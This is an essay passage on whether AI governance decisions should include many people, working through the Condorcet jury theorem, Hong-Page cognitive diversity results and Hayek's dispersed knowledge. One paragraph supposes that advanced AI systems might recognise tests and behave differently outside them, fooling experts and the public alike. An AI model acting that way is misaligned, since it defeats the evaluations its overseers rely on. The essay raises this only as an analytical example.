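The unilateralist's curse alone does not justify including many people, since giving the decision to one person removes it. Adding a few more people reduces ordinary error. If each person is wrong 10 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, a majority of five 0.9 per cent and a majority of seven 0.3 per cent.

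These gains have to be worth the delay. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, it would be worth waiting almost two years to replace one decider with a vote among five. Once the five were ready to vote, it would be worth waiting only about two more months for a procedure that never made mistakes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pooling the judgements of a few capable actors, and the curse gives little reason to consult everyone affected.

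The case for a wider group is stronger if the few share their mistakes. In the example with correlated errors, a perfect procedure would be worth about a year's extra delay, because even a unanimous vote of the five might reflect a single error. Adding more people who rely on the same sources would not help. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a guru whose followers make up 90 per cent of the population. On any topic where they all copy the guru, their agreement should count as only one opinion.

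Limiting the vote to those able to act could also bias it. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot carry out an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. In AI, these would include researchers who thought advanced systems too dangerous to build and so never joined or founded a leading laboratory. A vote among the laboratories would leave them out and overrepresent people who judged the risk acceptable.

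## Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

The low error rates of small committees are special cases of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It is the best-known mathematical argument that many people decide better than a few. If it applied directly to AI, the broad procedure's chance of choosing well, *q*, would be nearly 1, and only delay would count against inclusion. Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812, and scholars then forgot the theorem until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the 1950s (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*).

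### The theorem and its assumptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the assumptions in modern terms:

- The group chooses between two options, and one of them is correct however people vote.
- Every voter has the same *competence*, meaning the probability of picking the correct option, and it is above one half.
- The voters are *independent*, so one voter's error does not make another's more likely.
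- Everyone votes for the option they believe to be correct, and the majority wins.

Condorcet's conclusion is that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches 1. For an odd number *n* of voters with competence *c*, that chance is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *c*^*k* (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three voters at competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. The table gives the result for larger groups and for voters slightly worse than a coin toss.

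| Voters | Majority right, competence 0.6 | Majority right, competence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Both columns follow from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches *c*, so the majority is almost certainly right if *c* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. On a question that most people misjudge, a randomly chosen person would therefore be more likely to be right than a referendum. Surveys can partly establish whether the public is above or below one half on AI risk.

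### Five experts and a thousand lay voters

Defenders of broad procedures like the theorem because it seems to let a large group make up for its members' lack of expertise. Five experts with competence 0.8 reach the right answer by majority about 94 per cent of the time. A group of 1,001 lay voters with competence 0.52 does so about 90 per cent of the time. About 1,550 such voters would match the experts, and 10,001 would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

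However, the lay voters' result is very sensitive to their competence. At 0.51 instead of 0.52, a majority of the 1,001 voters is right only 74 per cent of the time, and at 0.48 only 10 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* gives the group sizes needed to pass 80 per cent accuracy: 17 voters at competence 0.6, 71 at 0.55, 1,771 at 0.51 and 7,083 at 0.505. Nobody can measure competence on an open question about AI to within one or two percentage points, so nobody can know which calculation applies. The experts' result is much less sensitive, since a majority of five would still be right about 90 per cent of the time if their competence were 0.75 rather than 0.8.

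The two groups can also be combined, though giving everyone an equal vote wastes much of what the experts know. Adding just two lay voters to the panel of five cuts its accuracy from 94 to 91 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most accurate rule for independent voters gives more weight to more competent ones. The standard weight is the logarithm of the odds that a voter is right, which gives one expert at 0.8 about 17 times the weight of a lay voter at 0.52. If all 1,006 people voted with those weights, they would be right between 97 and 98 per cent of the time, more often than either group alone.

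So even on Condorcet's own assumptions, the experts' higher competence is no reason to ignore everyone else. But someone has to decide how much weight each vote gets, and people who want to impose a settlement have an obvious motive to give their own votes too much.

### Shared evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that voters who don't influence one another may still not be independent. In their example, a government in late 2007 asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same published figures and use the same theories. If the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake, and consulting another hundred will not help.

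The majority in a very large group will almost always be right on questions where the shared evidence makes each voter more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong on questions where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the proportion of questions on which the evidence is sound. If the evidence misleads on one question in five, the limit is 80 per cent.

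For example, suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 40 per cent when it misleads. Average competence is then 56 per cent, and by Condorcet's formula a majority of 1,001 voters would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If we allow for the shared evidence, a majority is right 59 per cent of the time with three voters, 65 per cent with 11, 79 per cent with 101, and 80 per cent with either 1,001 or a million.

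More skilful voters do not remove the limit either. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as a jury grows, its accuracy converges to the probability that its evidence is not misleading, and that evidence can mislead even a perfectly competent observer. An extra juror adds only another reading of the same evidence.

A little copying has a similar effect. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) studies a model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If voters have competence 0.6 and one in six follows a leader who is wrong, the share of correct votes falls to five sixths of 0.6, or one half. With any more copying, a large electorate is wrong whenever its leader is wrong. For lay voters with competence 0.52, the threshold is one in 26. If a tenth of them copied a leader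 who was right 70 per cent of the time, an electorate of millions would also be right 70 per cent of the time.

Such influence could easily go unnoticed. Karge shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the probability of copying the leader. At the one-in-six threshold, the correlation is less than 0.03, which a pollster would struggle to detect.

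Most people learn about AI from the same news outlets, social media and popular chatbots, so a misleading story can reach nearly everyone at once. Experts share laboratories, university training and a few online forums. By Karge's formula, experts who are each right with probability 0.8 can tolerate much more copying, up to three in eight. But they may also copy more, particularly on questions like how hard alignment is, where few people have worked through the arguments for themselves.

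Asking AI systems for advice would not avoid the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often language models acting as judges made the same errors, and found that a panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the test items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would almost never all be wrong on the same item. With errors this closely correlated, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

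Shared errors also change what people should infer from agreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. A majority of AI experts can therefore be reliable even when some experts publicly disagree. Near-unanimity among people with the same training may reflect only a single shared error.

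### Why the two main assumptions conflict

A defender of the theorem could reply that voters are independent given their shared evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, accepts this but argues that it undermines the theorem's other assumption, that voters are competent. With the evidence held fixed, only private differences remain, such as how well each person slept, so independence is plausible. But competence now means the chance of being right on this particular question with this particular evidence. That chance may be 0.9 if the evidence is sound and 0.1 if it misleads, and one can't tell which without already knowing the answer.

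The alternative is to consider a whole class of questions, such as all criminal trials. The evidence in most trials is not misleading, so it is reasonable to think that judges are right more often than not. But the quality of the evidence varies between trials, so judges tend to err in the same ones. In Dietrich's extreme case, 99 of the first 100 voters are known to have chosen wrongly. The evidence was then probably misleading, so the last voter probably chose wrongly too.

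The dilemma is awkward for decisions about AI. Whether a worldwide halt next year would do more good than harm is a single question, and voters would all judge it from the same evidence. Suppose that advanced systems have behaved well in every test. They may be safe, or they may recognise tests and behave differently elsewhere. In the second case, the test results would mislead experts, officials and the public alike, and a vote could not reveal the error.

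It is also unclear what class of questions this one belongs to. People might be right about most new technologies but wrong about those that can cause a catastrophe without warning. Dietrich argues that we can expect competence above one half in any natural class, because people who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements. This argument works for a doctor who sees how patients fare, but it helps much less with extinction risks, because nobody has a record of past extinctions to learn from.

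### Versions with weaker assumptions

The best reply to these objections is to drop the claim that large groups are nearly infallible and defend only the claim that larger groups do better. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem to this effect. It requires voters to be independent only given their shared circumstances, and it allows their competence to fall below one half on some questions. However, competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls below one half by the same amount. For example, voters must face questions on which their competence is 0.6 at least as often as questions on which it is 0.4. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones, though the shared evidence limits how reliable any group can be.

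This condition is plausible but can fail. In another of their examples, half the questions are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are slightly misleading, with competence 0.49. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 only 51 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to get the misleading questions wrong. AI policy could be like this if most questions are routine and the important ones are slightly counterintuitive.

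*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) models voters who influence each other, and proves that a large majority remains more accurate than a single voter, though not infallible. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Krishna Ladha, who found that a majority can do especially well when different groups tend to make opposite mistakes, even if some voters know little. Ladha's finding is a reason to include people whose sources and habits of thought differ, which is separate from the argument for including more people.

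Larger groups may do better, but most of the gain still comes from the first few people. Suppose the evidence is sound four times out of five, and an expert is right 80 per cent of the time when it is sound and 20 per cent of the time when it misleads. One expert is then right 68 per cent of the time, a majority of five about 76.5 per cent, and a very large public at most 80 per cent. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, it is worth waiting up to about three years to replace a lone expert with the public, but only about ten months to replace the panel of five.

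Improving the evidence could help much more than adding voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion and education matter because they can turn misleading questions into ones that people usually get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more ambitious possibility, in which each voter produces new evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient. Several teams could test an AI model with methods they developed independently. If they all used the same benchmark, a flaw in it would mislead every team.

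### Votes about values

Some people use the theorem to argue that the public should choose the values of AI systems. Steingrüber and Baum examine this argument and raise two objections beyond the doubts about independence and competence. First, experts can use the theorem too. If moral philosophers each had competence 0.6, the table shows that a majority vote of 101 of them would already be right 98 per cent of the time. To favour the public, a democrat needs to show that the experts are less competent than they seem, or that they share more of their mistakes than the public does. Philosophers may share more mistakes, since they have similar educations and the public has lived a wider range of lives.

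Their other objection is that the theorem applies only when a question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, but many people want democratic alignment because they are unsure whether moral questions have correct answers. Someone who doubts that there is a correct answer to whether an AI should help people buy meat cannot easily argue that a majority would probably find it.

There are at least two good replies. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the correct answer need not be a truth independent of all human attitudes. It could be set by a standard that a society constructed, as long as the standard existed before the vote. Second, being unsure whether moral facts exist weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that a question has a correct answer, and the public would be ten percentage points more likely than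 the experts to find it, the public's expected advantage is six points.

A democrat can also avoid appealing to moral truth by asking people what would be good for them. Steingrüber and Baum treat this as a distinct argument, and note that its defenders must explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, as critics say happened with Brexit. If people judge their interests fairly well and their errors are independent, a majority vote will tend to find the option that is better for most of them. But each vote counts equally, however much is at stake for the voter. A rule for AI that saved 60 per cent of voters a few minutes a day would win even if it put the other 40 per cent out of work.

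Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of public and expert input may be best, at least for some uses of AI. For instance, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any it missed. This division would suit the theorem fairly well, because each group would vote on the questions where it is more competent.

### Which AI questions suit a vote

The theorem fits best when a question has two possible answers, someone will eventually learn which was correct, and the voters have separate information. For example, several teams could attack a safeguard in different ways and then vote on whether it can withstand attack. Users could also vote on whether an AI tutor helps their children, since each family has its own experience. A government would need answers to many of these narrower questions before it could design a settlement for the whole world.

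The jury theorem applies poorly to forecasts of exact dates. Even if dangerous AI will arrive in 2031, most well-informed people will reject the statement that it will arrive that year, because so many other years are possible. A vote on a range of dates, or an average of everyone's estimates, would be more useful.

Policy choices often have more than two options. Versions of the theorem cover these choices, and require only that each voter is more likely to choose the best option than any particular rival. The best option can win with 31 per cent support if three others have 23 per cent each. But if whoever writes the ballot leaves out the best option, voters cannot choose it, however many or competent they are.

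A complete AI settlement is harder still to judge, because it depends on danger, aims and side effects. Suppose a proposed treaty is sound on all three. If each voter has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each point, and supports the treaty only after accepting all three, only about 34 per cent will support it, and a large electorate would almost certainly reject it. If the same people voted on the three points separately, and their errors were independent, they would almost certainly get every one right.

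## Whether diverse groups solve problems better than the ablest

The jury theorem is about choosing between existing options. A different argument for including many people applies earlier, when those options are being designed. It depends on *cognitive diversity*, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a randomly selected team can find better solutions than a team of the best individuals.

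### Searching a ring of numbers

Hong and Page simulated a ring of 2,000 points, each representing a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has a rule of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 rules. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a searcher with the rule (3, 8, 2) that starts at point 1,987. It looks 3 points ahead, finds a lower value and stays. It then looks 8 points ahead, finds a higher value at point 1,995 and moves there. None of its steps from 1,995 leads to a higher value, so it stops with a value of 82.

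A searcher's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a team, the first member searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until nobody can find a higher point.

In one typical run, the best searcher averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and ten random searchers 85.6, but as teams the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. Over 50 runs, the average team scores were:

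| Team size and largest step | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 members, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 members, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

A team stops only when none of its members can find a higher point. The random teams did better because the best searchers have similar rules, so together they check fewer points. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, reran the simulation with steps up to 20 and listed the rules used by the ten best searchers and by one random team. The ten best used only 10 different step sizes between them, while the random team used 19. Counting the current point, the random team therefore stopped only at points that were the highest of 20, and the ten best at points that were the highest of 11. The highest of 20 random values averages about 95, and the highest of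 11 about 92. Both are close to the scores in the last row.

### The theorem and its conditions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem about such teams. In plain words, and including some conditions that critics later made explicit, it assumes the following:

- Everyone scores solutions on the same scale and recognises an improvement on seeing it, so nobody ever replaces a solution with a worse one.
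- No individual finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, someone in the population can find an improvement.
- No two solutions are equally good, and one individual is better on average than everyone else.
- The population contains unlimited copies of each individual, and a team of identical copies does no better than one of them.

Under these conditions, a large enough random team outperforms an equally large team of the best individuals from a big enough pool. The proof shows that, for each imperfect solution, a large random team almost certainly includes someone who can improve on it, so the team reaches the best solution. But the top performers in a huge pool are all copies of the single best individual, who sometimes gets stuck.

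Suppose three people are drafting an international limit on AI training, and that four drafts, A to D, are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. An engineer can turn A into B and C into D. A lawyer can only turn B into C, and a diplomat can only turn A into B. Averaged over the four starting drafts, the engineer reaches 75 and each of the others reaches 68.75. Ten copies of the engineer would still average 75, because they all get stuck at B. The lawyer and the diplomat together average 81.25, and all three together always reach D.

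Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example with this structure and says that a team without the ablest member cannot outperform that member. This is wrong by the theorem's own measure, because the lawyer and the diplomat together outperform the ablest member. But an engineer and a lawyer would do better still, so the example gives no reason to leave out the ablest person.

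### From random teams to democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to defend democracy. She argues that political problems are so unpredictable that nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking will matter. An organiser therefore cannot reliably pick the right mixture of people, and the easiest way to get cognitive diversity is to include everyone. When there are too many people to deliberate together, she favours choosing representatives by lottery. Holman and colleagues explain that she also rejects over-representing unusual thinkers, because nobody can foresee which questions will come up.

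This worry is plausible for AI. A government choosing a committee to design a training limit would probably think of chip engineers and arms-control lawyers, but might overlook an accountant who knows how companies split up to stay below a legal threshold.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends giving more political power to the knowledgeable, objects that an argument for including many people rather than a few does not justify including everyone. A country of 100 million adults that excluded the 10 million least informed would still have 90 million very different people. The simulation supports this objection. Doubling the random team from 10 members to 20 raised its score by only 0.19 points, because a team of 10 already has a 94 per cent chance of including a member with any given step size.

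Landemore replies that an electorate restricted in this way would eventually face a problem it needed the excluded people to solve. In a passage Romaniega quotes, she adds that one more uninformed voice would at most prolong a deliberation, because discussion filters out bad arguments. That delay could be harmful, but choosing participants by lottery would avoid much of it, since a fairly small random group can contain most of the relevant ways of thinking.

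### How much the theorem proves

Thompson found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it. They had not ruled out two solutions having equal value, and she gave an example in which such a tie leaves a whole team stuck. Adding the condition that there are no ties fixes this.

Her more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. She imagines six problem solvers, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption can solve the problem together. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best solver, who by assumption cannot always solve it alone. The first group's win is therefore unsurprising. The setup also doesn't match real hiring, where six applicants cannot fill fifty places. Romaniega agrees, and adds that real copies of a very able person would divide up the work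 instead of all getting stuck in the same place.

Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that this one still surprises people who trust experts. That is a fair defence of the theorem as mathematics, but it is less useful to someone who wants to apply the theorem. They must first show that the group can improve on every imperfect solution, which is most of what they hoped to learn from it.

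The theorem does not explain the simulation either. It assumes that someone can always find an improvement, but Thompson pointed out that everyone who reaches the second-highest point gets stuck there unless the highest is within the next 20 steps. On a ring of 2,000 points, it is outside that range about 99 per cent of the time. The assumption therefore nearly always fails in Hong and Page's simulation, though their random teams still won.

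Thompson attributed that success to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. She built teams as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median random team. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, thinks Daniel Kuehn and Daniel Singer have adequately answered this objection. Hong and Page's measure compares rules position by position, so it scores (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Singer proposed measuring how many of the possible steps a team's rules cover. Holman and colleagues built teams that covered the steps as evenly as possible, and these beat random teams in the original setting, so diversity in this sense does seem to explain the result.

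Romaniega also proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. In it, one member of the diverse team makes one particular solution worse, and the group stops if one member reverses another's change. The able team never makes a solution worse and always reaches the best one, while the diverse team sometimes gets stuck. Romaniega argues that this kind of mathematics, properly applied, supports including everyone above some threshold of ability, which is a form of rule by the able. However, Romaniega does not claim that the new theorem has any social content. Like the original, it assumes that one team always succeeds and the other sometimes fails, so it mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on whether members can make a solution worse.

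### Whether the model's best searchers are experts

An expert should succeed repeatedly on similar problems. Holman and colleagues tested whether the searchers did by dividing the ring in half and comparing each searcher's results on the two halves. Performance on one half explained only 1 per cent of the differences in performance on the other. The "best" searchers had been lucky with one set of random numbers, so the original simulation cannot show that diverse groups outperform experts.

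Holman and colleagues then made the ring smoother, so that nearby solutions had similar values. They placed random values some distance apart and filled the gaps with intermediate values. When the average distance was two points, performance on one half of the ring explained about 60 per cent of the differences in performance on the other half. At four points it explained about 90 per cent, and random teams of nine still won. The two kinds of team were roughly equal at five points, and teams of the best individuals usually won on smoother rings.

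The result also depends on how the team works. In the relay, the best teams on smooth rings consisted mostly of experts, with one or two random members. Hong and Page had also tried a tournament, in which everyone searches from the same point and the team moves to the best point that anyone finds. Holman and colleagues ran it on smoother rings and found that roughly equal mixtures of experts and random members did best. They concluded that the model gives no general support to either democracy or rule by experts.

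Landemore and Sakai searched 2,662 publications and found ten studies that reran or analysed the original model. In all eight simulation studies, including Hong and Page's own, diverse groups beat groups of the ablest on the least predictable problems. On more predictable problems, the ablest usually won in the relay, and the tournament results were mixed. Landemore and Sakai propose that ordinary citizens decide the least predictable political questions by default, and that experts have more power as questions become more predictable.

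Five of the eight studies used versions of the same computer model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which the review also includes, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's results but concluded that such models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

### Choices between two options

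Weymark (2015) showed in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem's conditions cannot all hold when there are only two options. Suppose the choice is between adopting a training limit and rejecting it, and one of these is better. The theorem requires that someone can improve on the worse option. The only way to do that is to switch to the better one, so that person always ends up with the best solution. But the theorem also requires that nobody always does. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a final vote for or against a treaty, though it might apply to drafting one.

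Duijf built a different model for choices between two options. Each person consults five of 13 or 17 sources of evidence, some more reliable than others. The model compares a team of the nine most accurate people with teams of nine whose sources overlap as little as possible. The diverse teams won when the sources were right 70 or 75 per cent of the time on average, but lost when the average was 55 or 60 per cent. At 65 per cent the results were close. It made little difference whether members shared their evidence or only their opinions.

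Two of Duijf's examples show why. Suppose a three-person team has 18 sources available. Each member consults three of them, and the team pools its evidence, follows the majority and breaks ties with a coin toss.

- If four sources are right 90 per cent of the time and the rest are no better than chance, experts who use the four good sources are right about 97 per cent of the time. A diverse team that happens to use only bad sources is right 50 per cent of the time.
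- If the four best sources are right 60 per cent of the time and the rest 59 per cent, experts who rely on those four are right about 65 per cent of the time. A diverse team that uses nine of the others is right about 71 per cent of the time.

Duijf estimates from studies of voters that ordinary citizens are more like the groups with poor sources, and concludes that small assemblies should put expertise before diversity if accuracy is all that matters. The estimate is rough and based on general political knowledge rather than knowledge of AI. The model does support diversity among people who already have fairly good evidence. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for votes, where getting people to copy an opinion leader less often can help more than making them more competent.

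Duijf's result appears to contradict Landemore and Sakai's, because diverse groups do better on easier problems in Duijf's model and on less predictable problems in theirs. The models treat bad contributions differently. On Hong and Page's ring, everyone can see when a proposed point is lower and ignores it, so an extra member can only help. In Duijf's model, nobody can tell which evidence is misleading, so it can change the group's answer. Whether to add inexperienced people therefore depends largely on how well the group can recognise mistakes.

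### Designing a limit on AI training

An international limit on AI training meets some of the theorem's conditions better than others. Suppose governments want to cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model. We can safely assume that nobody could write the best possible treaty alone.

It is also likely that someone could improve most flawed drafts. An engineer might notice that a company could evade a cap on each data centre's computing power by linking several centres together. A hospital researcher might notice that the cap would also stop a harmless model for designing drugs. But a future training method might need so little computing power that the cap becomes useless. If nobody foresees that method, every member gets stuck at the same draft, however diverse the group is.

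The condition that everyone recognises an improvement is harder to meet. The engineer can demonstrate the loophole and others can check it, but it is much less clear whether halving the cap would make the world safer. A lower cap might slow dangerous projects, or it might drive them into secret facilities. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises Landemore for relying on an "oracle assumption" and so underestimating the complexity of political problems. An oracle here is something that reveals which of two proposals is better, and none exists for the size of the cap.

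This affects how to apply Landemore and Sakai's rule, which seems to favour ordinary citizens on AI risk because AI risk is very unpredictable. Searchers on Hong and Page's ring are uncertain only about where the good solutions are, and they learn the exact value of any point they look at. With a training limit, people are also uncertain about how good a draft is, even after they have read it. Diversity helps much less with that kind of uncertainty, and in Duijf's model it can make the result worse.

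Members can also make a draft worse, which the theorem assumes they never do. A company's representative might add an exemption that looks technical but makes inspection impossible, and a well-meaning delegate might do the same by accident. Romaniega's theorem shows that one such change can reverse the result. A drafting group could reduce this danger by having independent specialists look for ways to evade each version before accepting it. These tests would also help others recognise real improvements.

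The assumption that the best individuals think alike is fairly realistic for AI developers, who share a similar background. But an organiser doesn't have to choose between ten people who think alike and ten random citizens. It could appoint able people from computer security, tax law, medicine and arms inspection, and add a few members by lottery in case it had overlooked something. The results of Holman and colleagues support such a mixture for problems where expertise is real.

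Finally, members of the simulated teams understand each other perfectly and without effort. Hong and Page admit that their model leaves out communication and learning, and that people who represent a problem differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions. They also cite evidence that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Translating and explaining proposals to a hundred delegations could take years, so a wider group must find improvements valuable enough to justify the delay.

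### Disagreement about the goal

Everyone in Hong and Page's model has the same goal. Governments negotiating a training limit would also disagree about what the limit is for. One might care most about preventing a catastrophe, and another about catching up with the leading AI powers. The first would lower the limit and the second would raise it again. If every change needed both governments' consent, the limit would stay where it started. Adding more perspectives would not settle the disagreement, because neither government has overlooked anything.

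We can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same forecast. Suppose all delegates believe a cap would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and delay new medicines by two years. If they then agree on whether to adopt the cap, their original dispute was about the facts. If they still disagree, they value safety and medicine differently, and they can't find out who is right by searching for better solutions.

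People with different goals can still help each other find better drafts. A delegate from a poor country might propose that states which accept inspections should get access to shared computers for medical research. A government that cares mainly about safety could welcome this because more states would then sign. The change would improve the draft by both their standards. Once a group has run out of changes like this, it has to vote or bargain. Landemore's account of democracy includes majority voting as well as deliberation, partly because deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

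An imposer with a single goal avoids this problem, so it meets the theorem's condition of a shared scale more easily than an inclusive group would. It could also get much of the benefit of cognitive diversity by hiring advisers from many fields and countries, without giving anyone else real influence over the decision. Those advisers could find loopholes and side effects. But if the imposer chose only people who shared its goal, they would be unlikely to notice that the goal itself was wrong.

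## Knowledge that no central designer has

Someone imposing an AI settlement could hire a thousand advisers and still lack most of the facts that decide how it works out in a particular town, hospital or household. These facts about local circumstances and wants are *dispersed knowledge*, meaning that many people each hold some of them and nobody has gathered them in one place. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single authority could plan a whole economy well without such knowledge, however able its staff. If he was right, the same problem limits how well anyone can design a worldwide AI settlement.

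### Hayek's argument

Hayek was contributing to the socialist calculation debate, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) recount in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so a planner could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Hayek answered that nobody could give the board that information.

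Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts. But almost everyone has some local knowledge that nobody else has. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full.

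A planning board could not collect such knowledge through regular reports, because much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Statisticians also have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

People also know things they cannot put into words. The philosopher of science Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues.

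Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions. They know very little about the rest of the economy, but he argued that prices give them the information they need to fit their decisions to it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A canning factory then has a reason to use less tin, perhaps by switching to glass. That makes glass scarcer, so its users economise too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes for glass and the goods made from it.

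When tin becomes scarcer, its higher price leads tens of thousands of people to use less of it without anyone ordering them to. Only a handful may know what happened to the supply, and users such as a canning factory don't need to know. Hayek did not think these adjustments were ever perfect, and he noted that they work less well when prices are slow to change.

### Why a cleverer planner does not solve the problem

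Some problems need only intelligence because they contain everything else required to solve them. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gives the examples of chess, where the strongest programs train entirely by playing themselves, and mathematics, where AI models are solving long-standing problems. But it argues that central planning fails because people hold productive knowledge privately and acquire it through their work. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this view, since it sells AI models that customers can adapt to their own needs, but the distinction is sound.

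Suppose an AI system for deciding which patients to see first would help in 600 of a country's 1,000 clinics and do harm in the other 400. A designer who knows only these totals can do no better than allow it everywhere, which is right for 600 clinics. A far more intelligent designer with the same totals would also get 600 right. If each clinic decides for itself and is right 75 per cent of the time, 750 clinics get the right decision.

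A survey would help the designer. Suppose it shows that 500 clinics keep good patient records, and that the system would help 400 of those but only 200 of the other 500. If the designer allows the system only where records are good, that decision is right for 700 clinics. This rule is still worse than local choice, but it would be better if the clinics were right only 65 per cent of the time. Hayek's argument therefore depends on local people understanding their circumstances, and with a new technology they may not.

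### What the designer of an AI settlement would need to know

Someone designing a full settlement for AI would need several kinds of local fact:

- **How people would use AI.** A tutoring system might replace a good teacher in one school and be the only teacher of physics in another.
- **Who would suffer.** National employment figures would not show that one town depends on a single call centre.
- **How people would adapt.** Workers might retrain, move away or retire early, and companies might reorganise to avoid a rule.
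- **What people want.** Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, point out that a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an AI that helps comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support. Cultures also disagree about whether frankness is honest or rude.

Surveys and consultations can recover some of this knowledge. A survey mostly gets answers to questions its designers thought to ask, while participants in a consultation can also raise problems that nobody had foreseen. But people who know their answers will affect a rule have a reason to exaggerate how much it would harm them, and ordinary consultations don't penalize exaggeration. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* discusses a remedy for property disputes, in which owners who try to block a development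 by claiming that their homes are worth $10 million must pay tax on that value.

Some knowledge does not exist until someone tries something. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research consistently suggested that nobody wanted a portable tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, went ahead anyway. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because the product itself partly created the desire for it. The same is probably true of many uses of AI. A designer who asked people today which uses a settlement should protect would learn little about uses that nobody has tried.

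### Markets are not votes

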